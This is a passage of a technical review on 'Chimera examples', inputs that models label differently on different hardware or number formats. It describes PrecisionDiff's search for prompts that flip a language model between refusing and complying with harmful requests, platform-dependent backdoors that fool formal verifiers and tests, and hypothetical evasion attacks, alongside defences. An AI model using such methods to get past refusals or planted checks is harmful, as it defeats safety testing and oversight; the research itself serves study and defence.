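These experiments changed the inputs on one platform, whereas two backends receive the same input and introduce their differences inside the model. Those differences could plausibly vanish or grow in the same way, but Islam and colleagues did not compare backends. The altered embeddings also do not correspond to any text a user could type. For ordinary prompts, the average margin was between 0.5 and 1, and the tiny changes left that average the same to four decimal places in three of four combinations of model and dataset. Islam and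 colleagues suggest that rounding explains failures in systems where several language models work together, but they did not test one.

Choosing a token normally discards small numerical differences. If two backends choose the same token, the next step starts from the same word, and earlier rounding differences survive only in the stored calculations for the preceding text. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines loops that instead feed the model's output back as continuous numbers, which preserves small differences. In an exploratory test on 128 additions in bfloat16 on an H100, changing only how requests were batched changed 47% of a small model's answers and 41% of a larger one's. Restoring the stored calculations and logits from a reference run before each step reduced these shares to 0.8% and zero, so almost all the changed answers depended on differences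 carried from one step to the next.

### Searching for prompts that split two number formats

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, deliberately tried to make copies of a model in different number formats disagree, which the studies above did not. Their method, PrecisionDiff, gives both copies the same harmful request followed by some extra text. It adjusts the extra text to push one copy towards refusing and the other towards complying, much like the opposing pushes in the image search.

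Because tokens cannot change gradually as pixels can, PrecisionDiff uses the gradients from both copies of the model only to suggest replacement tokens. It tries a sample of the suggestions on both copies, keeps the best one and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested 50 requests on each of four models, with up to 500 rounds per request. A search succeeded if one copy of the model refused and the other did not. The success rate between bfloat16 and float16 ranged from 68% to 96% and averaged 84.0%. It averaged 83.4% between bfloat16 and 16-bit integers, and 99.5% between 16-bit and 8-bit integers.

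They also compared PrecisionDiff with simpler methods on bfloat16 and float16, allowing 200 rounds:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (automated random mutation) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Standard gradient-guided attack on the float16 copy | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack on images, the standard attack uses only one version of the model. It finds disagreements less often than the two-copy search, and the gap is especially large on Llama-2, where the standard attack rarely succeeds but the two-copy search usually does.

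The label here records whether the model refuses, so a changed label is more meaningful than a change of wording. However, the test for a refusal is crude. It checks the first sentence for typical refusal phrases, and an answer without one is not necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automated checks can misjudge borderline answers.

Their explanation of which copy complies is also doubtful. They treat bfloat16 as the higher-precision format, although it has fewer significant digits than float16. They argue that most models learned to refuse in bfloat16 and are therefore safer in that format. With 200 rounds, three of the four models did more often comply in float16 and refuse in bfloat16 than the reverse, but Llama-2 showed the opposite pattern, by 72% to 68%.

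These prompts are not strictly Chimera examples. Converting a model to a new number format can round its weights, and an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the two copies may no longer have the same parameters. When Wang and colleagues ran both copies in the same format, the outputs were identical bit for bit. This control shows that the format caused the disagreements, but it also means the experiment did not compare different backends at equal precision.

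The success rate for Llama-2 between bfloat16 and float16 rose from 68% to 90% when random sampling was switched on. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling amplifies small differences between the formats. Chance could also contribute, since a model that is almost equally likely to refuse or comply may do either on different draws. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their same-format control used sampling.

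### Splitting backends at the same precision

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, come closest to Chimera examples for language models. They wanted to identify a service's engine, GPU and attention backend (the library that computes attention) from its answers alone. They ran three models in bfloat16 on 30 combinations of these components. One of their prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, with only yes or no as an answer:

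| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

Wimbauer and colleagues report that only one of the three combinations changed the answer, so the tie in the second row must have come out as "no". The last two rows used the same model, number format, question, GPU and attention backend. Only the engine differed, and the answer changed. If both engines passed the same tokens to the model, this is a Chimera example in which the label is the answer itself. That condition matters because Pape and colleagues found other engines adding tokens without notice.

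The lead of "yes" over "no" rises from −0.5 logits in the first row to 0.25 in the last. This shift of 0.75 is large, equal to six bfloat16 steps for numbers between 16 and 32. A question's answer can therefore change between backends even if "yes" and "no" are not nearly tied on some of them.

Wimbauer and colleagues selected this question from a pool of 5,000 yes/no questions from an existing collection and 1,950 other prompts, such as requests to repeat a rare word. They kept the prompts that helped to tell the systems apart, but did not construct this one to split the backends. Under greedy decoding, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components without error. They tested on the same systems that had supplied the training answers, so this amounts to matching a stored pattern. At a temperature of 0.9, average accuracy in identifying the GPU type fell to 58%, compared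 with 33% for guessing.

Near-ties are common enough for this kind of selection to work. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for "border inputs", prompts whose first output token varies even at temperature zero. They tried 20,000 very short prompts on each of nine models while simulating other users' requests, and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or about 0.5 to 6% of the prompts. They also tested 131 commercial services and found at least one border input for 78% of them. Border inputs for one provider's service were more likely to work on another provider's service if both ran the same model, but hardly more likely if the models differed.

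Chauvin and colleagues use border inputs, which are prompts near a decision boundary, to detect when a provider changes its model. The variation they observe occurs within one service, so it does not show that two backends consistently disagree. But their method finds such prompts efficiently, without access to the model's logits or gradients.

People have searched large pools of prompts and found some that a model answers differently on two backends at the same precision. Nobody appears to have published a method that constructs such a prompt for two chosen backends and an unaltered model, as the image search does for images. Zhang and colleagues' text version of their image method was unstable, and the published tests of PrecisionDiff cover only different number formats. For a simple decision such as yes or no, trying thousands of ordinary questions on both backends may be enough.

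## Why robustness tests and formal proofs can miss these inputs

Developers can check how a classifier reacts to small input changes by attacking it or by trying to prove mathematically that its output stays the same. Neither check is likely to reveal a Chimera example, because both examine a single function, and a model that runs on several backends computes a different function on each.

### What a test and a certificate claim

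A classifier h is robust at an input x within a distance r if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The distance may be the largest change to any one pixel or the ordinary Euclidean distance.

A robustness test searches for counterexamples by running an attack on each test image, and reports how many images keep the correct label. The attack usually follows the gradient in small steps, staying within distance r of the image. It may miss a counterexample, so surviving it doesn't prove that an image is robust. A certificate is a proof that no counterexample exists. Programs that issue certificates are called verifiers, and a verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that isn't robust.

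The results of robustness tests and formal proofs depend on which version of the model's computation they examine. A test checks the labels the model produces on one machine. Most verifiers analyse the model in exact arithmetic, which no backend uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply between layers. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floats it returns 0.9375 for 15 and only 0.93749994 for 15.00000286.

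If a certificate held on two backends that agreed about x, both would give that same label to every input within distance r of x, so none of those inputs could be a Chimera example. A certificate in exact arithmetic guarantees only that the class of x scores highest everywhere within r. Its margin may be smaller than the rounding errors, and then the backends can still disagree. In an ordinary network, this can happen only where the certified region almost touches the decision boundary. Most Chimera examples lie at the boundary, where a verifier could not certify them for any useful r, so they don't contradict any certificate.

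### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that certificates can fail at the edge of the certified region. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that computes the smallest lead the correct class can have within r and certifies the image if that lead is positive. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and ran them with five of PyTorch's methods for computing convolutions, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. The attack has three steps:

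1. Darken a certified image until it only just keeps its certificate. Reducing its brightness by another ten-millionth would lose it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within r on which the correct class has almost no lead.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 2·10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead on the chosen implementation.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each dataset on five implementations and found a false certificate in 82 of 320 attempts. In 18 cases, the image from the second step already had the wrong label. Winograd's algorithm, which has the largest rounding errors of the five methods, accounted for 32 of the false certificates. The verifier often ran out of time in the second step, so the total does not measure what share of certificates is vulnerable.

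These images are not feasible inputs, because rounding to 8 bits would erase such small changes. Jia and Rinard also looked for a separate image for each implementation, and they don't report whether two implementations classified the same image differently.

Jia and Rinard had less success with CROWN, a verifier that saves time by using looser bounds. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds excluded the borderline cases. To produce a failure that CROWN missed, they had to build a network themselves. In this network, one class's logit comes from a neuron whose output in exact arithmetic is always zero within r, though only barely. The other class's logit is fixed at 10⁻⁷, so CROWN proves that the second class always wins. On all five implementations, they found inputs for which rounding errors lifted the neuron's output above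 10⁻⁷ and changed the label.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier also runs on a computer and makes its own rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that exploit rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified distances, and proposes interval arithmetic as a defence. This method replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the final interval always contains the exact result.

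Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this solves the wrong problem. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce with its number format, hardware, software and order of operations, including outputs that vary between runs.

A sum of three numbers shows that the two properties differ. Let ω be 2²⁴, so that the next 32-bit float is ω + 2. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + ω makes no rounding error, and its interval contains only the exact sum, ω + 2. A backend that computes (ω + 1) + 1 loses both 1s to rounding, as in the five-pixel example, and returns ω, which is outside that interval.

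Szász and colleagues prove that the verifier's interval contains the backend's result if both use the same order and number format. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, in which case an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

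Some verifiers widen their intervals to allow for rounding in the deployed network, but the intervals can still miss the network's actual output. Suppose the sum consists of ω and nine 1s. A backend that starts with ω and adds the 1s one at a time returns ω, because each addition rounds back to ω. A verifier that adds the 1s first allows only for the rounding errors that occur in that order, so its lower bound stays above ω.

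To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in a digit classifier. Each backdoor has a detector neuron that adds fixed numbers whose sum depends on the floating-point arithmetic used. The simplest computes ω + 1 − ω for a large constant ω, which gives 0 in 32-bit floats and 1 in 64-bit floats. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or shifts all its logits by one position, which changes every label. Its accuracy is 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other.

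Three other networks, Order1 to Order3, detect the order of addition. The eight test environments combined two frameworks, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. Order1 was active in five of them, Order2 in one, and Order3 in none. In PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 changed the labels of single images but not of images in batches of ten.

If a backdoor is active in one environment and inactive in another, every image is a Chimera example for that pair, even if its margin is large. The margin condition still holds because the backdoor makes the logits differ greatly between the two environments.

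Szász and colleagues gave the networks to eight verifiers, with 100 images each:

| Verifiers | Number format | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN BaB, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |

Verifiers that missed a backdoor typically certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images, about as many as for the clean network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected the Order1 backdoor, but only because their own arithmetic happened to activate it.

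The verifiers certified the number-format and Order2 networks, which then misclassified almost everything in a real environment. The Order3 failures are less serious. They show only that the verifiers offer no guarantee, since no tested environment used a harmful order. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who inspects the networks can easily spot the backdoors' very large weights. The experiments show the risk of certifying a model from an untrusted supplier, but they give little evidence of how often certificates fail for honestly trained models.

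### When the order changes between runs

On a single GPU, atomic additions can happen in a different order from one run to the next. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the label when the input stays the same. They began with a classifier that computes one sum of 1,000 products, and placed inputs on its decision boundary. Across 1,000 real runs, the output covered only about 30% of the range they found by trying different orders systematically. Repeating a test many times can therefore miss orders that would change the label.

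An attacker can make a harmful order more likely by running other work on the same GPU. Shanmugavelu and colleagues did this by running large matrix multiplications in a separate process, which changes how the chip schedules the threads. Their attack tries different matrix sizes, observes the labels and uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier ones, to find the size that most often produces the wanted label. For inputs close enough to the boundary, the best size succeeded in at least 82.7% of runs. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or to the input, but must be able to run work on the same GPU and observe many repeated classifications.

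They also search for harmful orders directly, to estimate the worst case without all these runs. The method writes an order as a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that rearranges the products before the model adds them. Gradient-based search requires quantities that can change gradually, so the method temporarily allows fractions in the table. It adjusts these fractions to increase the model's error, converts the result to the nearest real order and checks whether the label changes.

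Gradients can't identify which real order has the worst rounding errors, just as they can't identify where two backends disagree. The fractional tables can still have a gradient that looks useful because they may count some products more than once and others less than once. Shanmugavelu and colleagues call the method a heuristic and don't claim that it always finds a harmful order if one exists.

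The search also assumes that the GPU can perform the additions in any order. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a particular machine, but it may include orders that never occur. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared the order of additions in different runs on a GH200 GPU using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values were between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the real orders varied considerably but were much more similar to each other than arbitrary orders would be.

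Both methods were tested on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These models add up information from each item's neighbours, and a widely used PyTorch library does this in no fixed order by default. In an ordinary test on unaltered inputs, one ten-layer model labelled an average of 405 out of 500 correctly. An outside workload reduced this to 403, and the learned orders reduced it to 402. The effect was larger for inputs that a conventional attack had already moved towards the boundary between classes.

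Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overstate robustness by up to 4.6%, a figure they attribute to one attack. In their results table, the number of correct labels under that attack falls from 316 to 303 with the workload and to 298 with the learned orders. These are drops of 2.6 and 3.6 percentage points, or 4.1% and 5.7% of the original score, so neither calculation gives 4.6%. The largest drop in the table is 3.8 points, and the averages didn't change in 8 of the 21 settings.

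So a few percentage points is a fair upper estimate for this model. The researchers counted an input as wrong if any of 10,000 runs misclassified it. Ordinary repetition would not have revealed the problem, because the averages still matched those of the deterministic test. These inputs aren't strictly Chimera examples, because a single platform returns both labels, but each fixed order would act like a separate backend.

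### Adding a safety allowance for rounding

One possible remedy is to add a small safety margin for rounding errors. For example, a developer could verify a model for r = 0.1 but claim robustness only for r = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors, so a fixed margin doesn't guarantee robustness.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that already has some slack. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the predicted class's lead over a rival can change with the input. If the lead at x exceeds L·r, the predicted class stays ahead of that rival for every input within distance r of x. L is usually an overestimate, and the resulting slack might be large enough to cover rounding errors.

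The certificates mostly held for three ordinary networks. Murray found false ones only at distances between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, and none for 8-bit test images at the usual distances. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, a search found another 8-bit image within the certified distance that received a different label.

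The allowance therefore has to depend on the weights. Let m̂(x) be the lead that a backend computes at x. Murray's condition is

m̂(x) − L·r − E₀ − Eᵣ > 0,

where E₀ limits the difference between the computed and exact leads at x, and Eᵣ limits it for every input within r. The argument starts from the computed lead at x and subtracts E₀ to get a lower limit on the exact lead there. Subtracting L·r extends this limit to any other input x′ within r, and subtracting Eᵣ gives a limit on the computed lead at x′. If the condition holds for every rival class, the label can't change.

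To find E₀ and Eᵣ, the method starts with a standard limit on the error of a sum of n products:

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|),

ignoring a tiny term for numbers near zero. For 32-bit floats u is 2⁻²⁴, and the first factor is about n·u if n is not too large. The limit holds for any order of addition. For 1 + 1 + ω it allows an error of about 3, so it covers the result ω that the interval missed. The Order3 detector adds 512 ones, ω and −ω. Its exact sum is 512, and the limit allows an error of about 1,028, which covers the harmful result of 0 that all eight verifiers missed. The method must also check that no intermediate result becomes too large for the number format, because the limit doesn't apply after an overflow.

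Because the argument uses the exact lead, a certificate based on one backend's output rules out Chimera examples within r of x for all backends that meet the same error limits. If r is zero, the condition requires a lead of more than 2E₀. This is the margin condition, used here to test whether backends can classify x differently.

The allowance can be expensive because it assumes the worst in every layer. If ten successive layers can each double an error, the method must count the original error 1,024 times, although real errors rarely grow that much. Murray compared the share of test images that could be certified in exact arithmetic and for 32-bit floats. A third calculation reduces the allowance by measuring how far the 32-bit model departs from a more precise 64-bit run:

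| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | With allowance | With measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| FMNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

On CIFAR-10, the rounding allowance is large relative to L·r because the images have many more pixel values and the certified distance is smaller. Depth alone doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. With 16-bit floats, the method certified nothing for any network. With 32-bit floats, GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

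For larger models, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares worst-case error limits for single operations with errors measured on four types of GPU. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the limits were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured errors. Yao and colleagues consider them too conservative to carry through a deep network. Measured errors would give a much smaller allowance, but measurements can miss a rare order of operations, as the 10,000 repeated runs did.

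Even a proof that allows generously for numerical error covers only backends that meet its assumptions. Murray excludes combined operations, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators. Jia and Rinard point out that using Winograd's convolution algorithm would also invalidate such a guarantee or require a new analysis. The proof may therefore not cover the GPU convolutions that make Chimera examples easiest to find.

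The remaining option is to verify the program that actually runs, including its order of operations. General software verifiers can do this in principle. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces and a wrong one on 3%.

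## What is at risk when one model is served on mixed hardware

These gaps in tests and proofs matter because many models run on more than one platform. Developers often test a classifier on a workstation with a modest GPU and then move it to production servers with faster accelerators. A carmaker might train and test a model in a data centre and then install it on a chip in each vehicle. Phones and cars often use integer arithmetic to save power, but converting a model to integers may change its parameters.

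Large online services mix hardware to get enough capacity. Anthropic runs its language model Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers can reach it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company applies strict equivalence standards so that users get answers of the same quality on every platform. But two platforms can do equally well on average and still answer a particular prompt differently.

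Customers do not always know which hardware they are using. Zhang and colleagues point out that marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which offer models from many providers, often obscure the hardware.

### Faults in Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. They were accidents, not attacks.

| Fault | Cause | Numerical? |
|---|---|---|
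| Requests went to the wrong servers | Routing error | No |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | Misconfigured TPU servers | Anthropic mentions no rounding problem |
| Likely tokens went missing | Compiler bug on TPUs | Not in itself, but a numerical repair exposed it |

The routing error sent short prompts to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer ones. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

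The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Claude computes token probabilities in bfloat16, but part of the TPU works natively in 32-bit floats. To save time, the TPU's compiler, XLA, can convert some operations to the 32-bit format. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

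A simplified case shows how rounding can eliminate the most likely token. Suppose its probability is 0.4005 in 32-bit floats, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one step records 0.4005 as the highest probability and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability reaches that value, the leading token is dropped. This can happen even if the runner-up has a probability of only 0.1. The margin condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the software correctly picks the highest score from the logits.

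Anthropic first added a workaround for the mismatch. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. The TPU program used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

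Only the December 2024 fault was clearly numerical. Anthropic does not report any prompt that reliably got one answer on TPUs and another on GPUs, so none of the faults is a documented Chimera example. But the faults reached users even though Anthropic was trying to keep its platforms equivalent.

### Checking on one platform and acting on another

A Chimera example could do harm when one platform checks an input and another acts on it. Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to decide which products need an age check. An employee previews the label of each new photograph on an office computer, and a GPU server later assigns the final label. A seller of knives could submit a photograph that the office computer labels "knife" and the server labels "spoon". The employee would see the correct label, but the shop would sell the knife without checking the buyer's age.

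Möller and colleagues have demonstrated the main thing this attack needs, an ordinary 8-bit image that a CPU and a GPU label differently. The rest of the attack is hypothetical. It is harder than the published success rates suggest, because those rates include conflicts in either direction and the seller needs "knife" on the office computer and "spoon" on the server. If both directions are equally likely, only half of the conflicts are useful. At a success rate of 9%, the seller would then need about 100 starting images for a 99% chance of a useful conflict, compared with 49 for a conflict in either direction. Continuing the search after a conflict in the wrong direction might reduce that number.

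The upload also has to preserve the exact pixels. Many websites resize or recompress photographs, which can easily move an image out of a conflicting region. The seller would have to know how the shop processes images and include those steps in the search.

A similar attack on a language model, also hypothetical, could use the prompts described earlier that a model refuses in one number format and answers in another. A developer who tests a model in bfloat16 but serves it in 8-bit integers could approve its response to such a prompt and then serve users a different response.

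### Failures that investigators cannot reproduce

Engineers usually start an investigation by reproducing the failure, which may be impossible on a different platform. Anthropic's compiler bug is a documented case that arose by accident. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

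Other circumstances made the investigation harder. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

Hypothetically, an attacker might create such confusion on purpose. If an investigator at the shop reruns the knife photograph on the office computer, it gets the correct label again. The investigator may then conclude that the server had a temporary fault or that the log is wrong.

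The logits would give the investigator a clue. By the margin condition, the two leading classes must be nearly tied on both platforms, so the office computer would report "knife" with barely more support than "spoon". A clear photograph of a knife should not produce such a tie, whereas the shirt picture that Schlögl and colleagues altered was nearly tied on every processor. A tie would be a reason to repeat the test on the server's own hardware, but it would not prove that anyone manipulated the picture, since ordinary images occasionally produce one too.

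### Redundant systems that disagree

Some safety-critical machines run two or more computers side by side and compare their results. Using different processors protects against a defect in one type of chip, but it also means the computers can give different results for the same input when neither is faulty. If there are only two, the comparison doesn't show which result is right, and the machine may have to stop or hand control to a person. An attacker could try to cause a shutdown with such an input, regardless of which label is correct.

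If a redundant system runs the model on three computers and takes the majority label, two matching results override a third that differs. But if an image gets a different label on each computer, there is no majority. Möller and colleagues have made images that get three different labels, but nobody appears to have used one against a redundant system.

An attack through a camera would be especially difficult. Sensor noise and small changes in light often alter many pixels by a grey level or more between frames, which is enough to move the input out of all but the largest regions where the backends disagree. A specially painted road sign would therefore not keep two computers disagreeing for long. The attacker would probably have to feed the same digital image directly to both. Without an attacker, disagreements should be rare and usually disappear with the next frame.

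### Labels that reveal the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a model's output can reveal which hardware produced it. Schlögl and colleagues did this with their boundary samples for licence checks. They acknowledge that making the samples look ordinary does not fully hide them, because a customer who can run the model on several types of processor can find the images whose labels change.

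Zhang and colleagues consider the reverse case, where a customer wants to check on a provider. Someone who pays for a language model on Nvidia H100s cannot directly verify that the provider uses them. The provider could save money by using cheaper GPUs or a compressed version of the model. It could also run the model in a country the contract rules out, or on GPUs without the protected mode that shields a customer's data.

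Besides the constructed images described earlier, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that needs no special inputs. They prompt a language model for random words, record the logits of the most likely tokens, and train a simple classifier to recognise patterns in those logits. The customer has to collect the training data by running the same model on every platform under consideration. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60,000 tokens per platform, which would cost at most about $3 at the prices they quote.

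On Llama-3.1-8B, the method distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention kernel with an average accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It made no errors on the nine combinations that used bfloat16 and was right 64 to 74% of the time on the nine that used float16. In a more realistic test on rented servers running SGLang, it was 99.1% accurate over 16 combinations. It was 96.4% accurate on a mix of Nvidia, AMD and Amazon accelerators in two number formats.

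The results were much weaker when the customer did not have the model. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested whether it could identify which of four number formats others used. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. These tests did not try to distinguish GPUs. Even with the model, the customer has to match the provider's batch size, because changing it alters the logits. The method also cannot distinguish GPUs that give identical results. It can therefore support a suspicion about a provider, but a customer who does not have the model or know the batch size should not rely on it.

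Identifying the hardware can also help an attacker, who needs to know which backends a service uses before searching for an input that the model classifies differently on them. Keeping the hardware secret offers less protection if the service's outputs can reveal it.

### Models altered by their supplier

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could change only the input. Möller and colleagues built backdoors that make an image classifier label a chosen image differently on two GPUs. Here the attacker is a supplier who alters the classifier before handing it over, for example by uploading it to a public site such as Hugging Face.

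The tests covered three classifiers on five Nvidia GPU platforms in three number formats. Success averaged at least 94% for every combination of GPU, classifier and format, except with the two GPUs whose ResNet outputs were identical. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change.

A harder test required exactly one platform to misclassify the image while all the others labelled it correctly. This worked in at least 90% of attempts for 11 of the 14 combinations of platform and classifier, and in 64 to 69% for the other three, which all used the vision transformer. A model can hold only a few such backdoors. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four chosen images but became ineffective with larger sets.

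Loose and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, report altered language models whose behaviour depends on the platform or on whether a compiler has optimised them.

A test result therefore holds for the platform used in the test. For an unaltered classifier in 32-bit floats, this limits claims about average accuracy only slightly. It matters more for claims about a particular input, such as "the model labels this photograph correctly". It matters most when the user has no reason to trust the model's supplier, because the supplier may have designed the model to behave well on the tester's machine.

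Testing on the production hardware does not fully solve the problem. If a supplier has chosen four images to trigger a backdoor, testing will miss it unless the test set happens to include one of them. The dependence on hardware is more useful to the attacker after an incident, when the victim knows which image caused the error but an investigator who reruns it on a development machine sees the correct label.

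### How much a Chimera example adds

An attacker with full access to a model can use an ordinary adversarial example instead of a chimera example. It can make the model give the wrong label on every backend, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use. Schlögl and colleagues point out that it is also easier to find, because it does not have to fall in the narrow gap between two decision boundaries. If the shop had no preview, the knife seller would do better with an ordinary adversarial example.

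Chimera examples are also fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that two platforms classified some of the images differently only at a few batch sizes. On a busy service, an attacker usually controls neither the batch size nor which machine handles a request. Möller and colleagues concede that this brittleness would make attacks much harder for anyone without access to the model and backends.

Altered models have a similar weakness. When Möller and colleagues ran their altered 32-bit classifiers in mixed precision, which uses a shorter format for some operations, only about 10 to 25% of the backdoors still worked.

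A Chimera example, however, lets an attacker target one backend and more easily deny the manipulation. An ordinary adversarial example would have been labelled "spoon" in the shop's preview, and the employee would have noticed. It would also have kept its wrong label when an investigator reran it, making the manipulation easier to find. In 2021, Schlögl and colleagues described inputs that get different labels on different processors as "interesting new tools" for adversarial machine learning.

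Both advantages depend on someone looking at the result from a second platform. Without that check or a later investigation, a Chimera example is just a less reliable adversarial example, so an attacker would rarely prefer one, at least against an unaltered model. Altered models are more concerning because the supplier can use an unmodified photograph and choose the hardware on which the model misclassifies it.

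Attackers will probably have this opportunity for as long as manufacturers tune their libraries to different hardware. In BIFOLD's article, Rieck says that the attack surface "cannot be easily eliminated".

Möller, Schlögl, Zhang and their colleagues ran all their demonstrations on their own machines or rented servers. None of their papers documents an outsider attacking a working system. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a victim who reruns the input on another machine may see the correct label and never report an attack.

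## Defences and what they cost

Some defences make Chimera examples harder to find. Others remove the numerical differences behind them, or catch near-ties before anyone acts on the label.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence against ordinary adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Möller and colleagues tried this on their FMNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They had to use ordinary adversarial examples instead of Chimera examples because training runs on a single backend.

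The success rate of the Chimera search fell by 30 to 40%. This must be a relative drop, because most pairs of backends started below 25%. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall to between 12 and 14%. Adding more steps to the search's opening phase recovered some of the loss.

Adversarial training hinders only the first phase of the search, which approaches the decision boundary much like an ordinary attack. It moves the boundary away from ordinary images, so a search with a fixed number of steps is less likely to get close enough, but extra steps make up for the distance. Once the image reaches the boundary, the backends still round differently. Retraining can move the boundary but not remove it, because any classifier that uses more than one label has one.

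The defence also takes a lot of computation. If the attack used in training takes ten steps, the developer must compute about ten extra gradients for each image in every pass through the data.

### Keyed noise

Möller and colleagues propose a different defence, keyed noise, which needs no retraining. The defender chooses a secret key s, such as a random string of bits. For each input x, the system then does the following:

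1. It seeds a cryptographically secure random number generator with x and s.
2. It uses the generator's output to change each pixel value by a random amount of up to d ULPs.
3. It classifies the changed input and returns the label.

The labelling function of backend i becomes

hᵢ(x) = argmaxₖ fᵢ(x + ζ_d(x, s))ₖ,

where ζ_d(x, s) is the noise. The same image always gets the same noise, so predictions stay repeatable and an attacker learns nothing by sending an image twice. Changing a single pixel produces completely different noise. Someone who knows the method and the value of d, but not the key, cannot compute the noise for any image.

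The noise has to be larger than the regions where the backends return different labels. If an attacker places an image in a region 100 ULPs wide and the noise moves its pixels by up to 100,000 ULPs, the noisy image will almost certainly land outside the region, where both backends return the same label. The attacker can't correct for this without knowing in which direction the noise will move the image.

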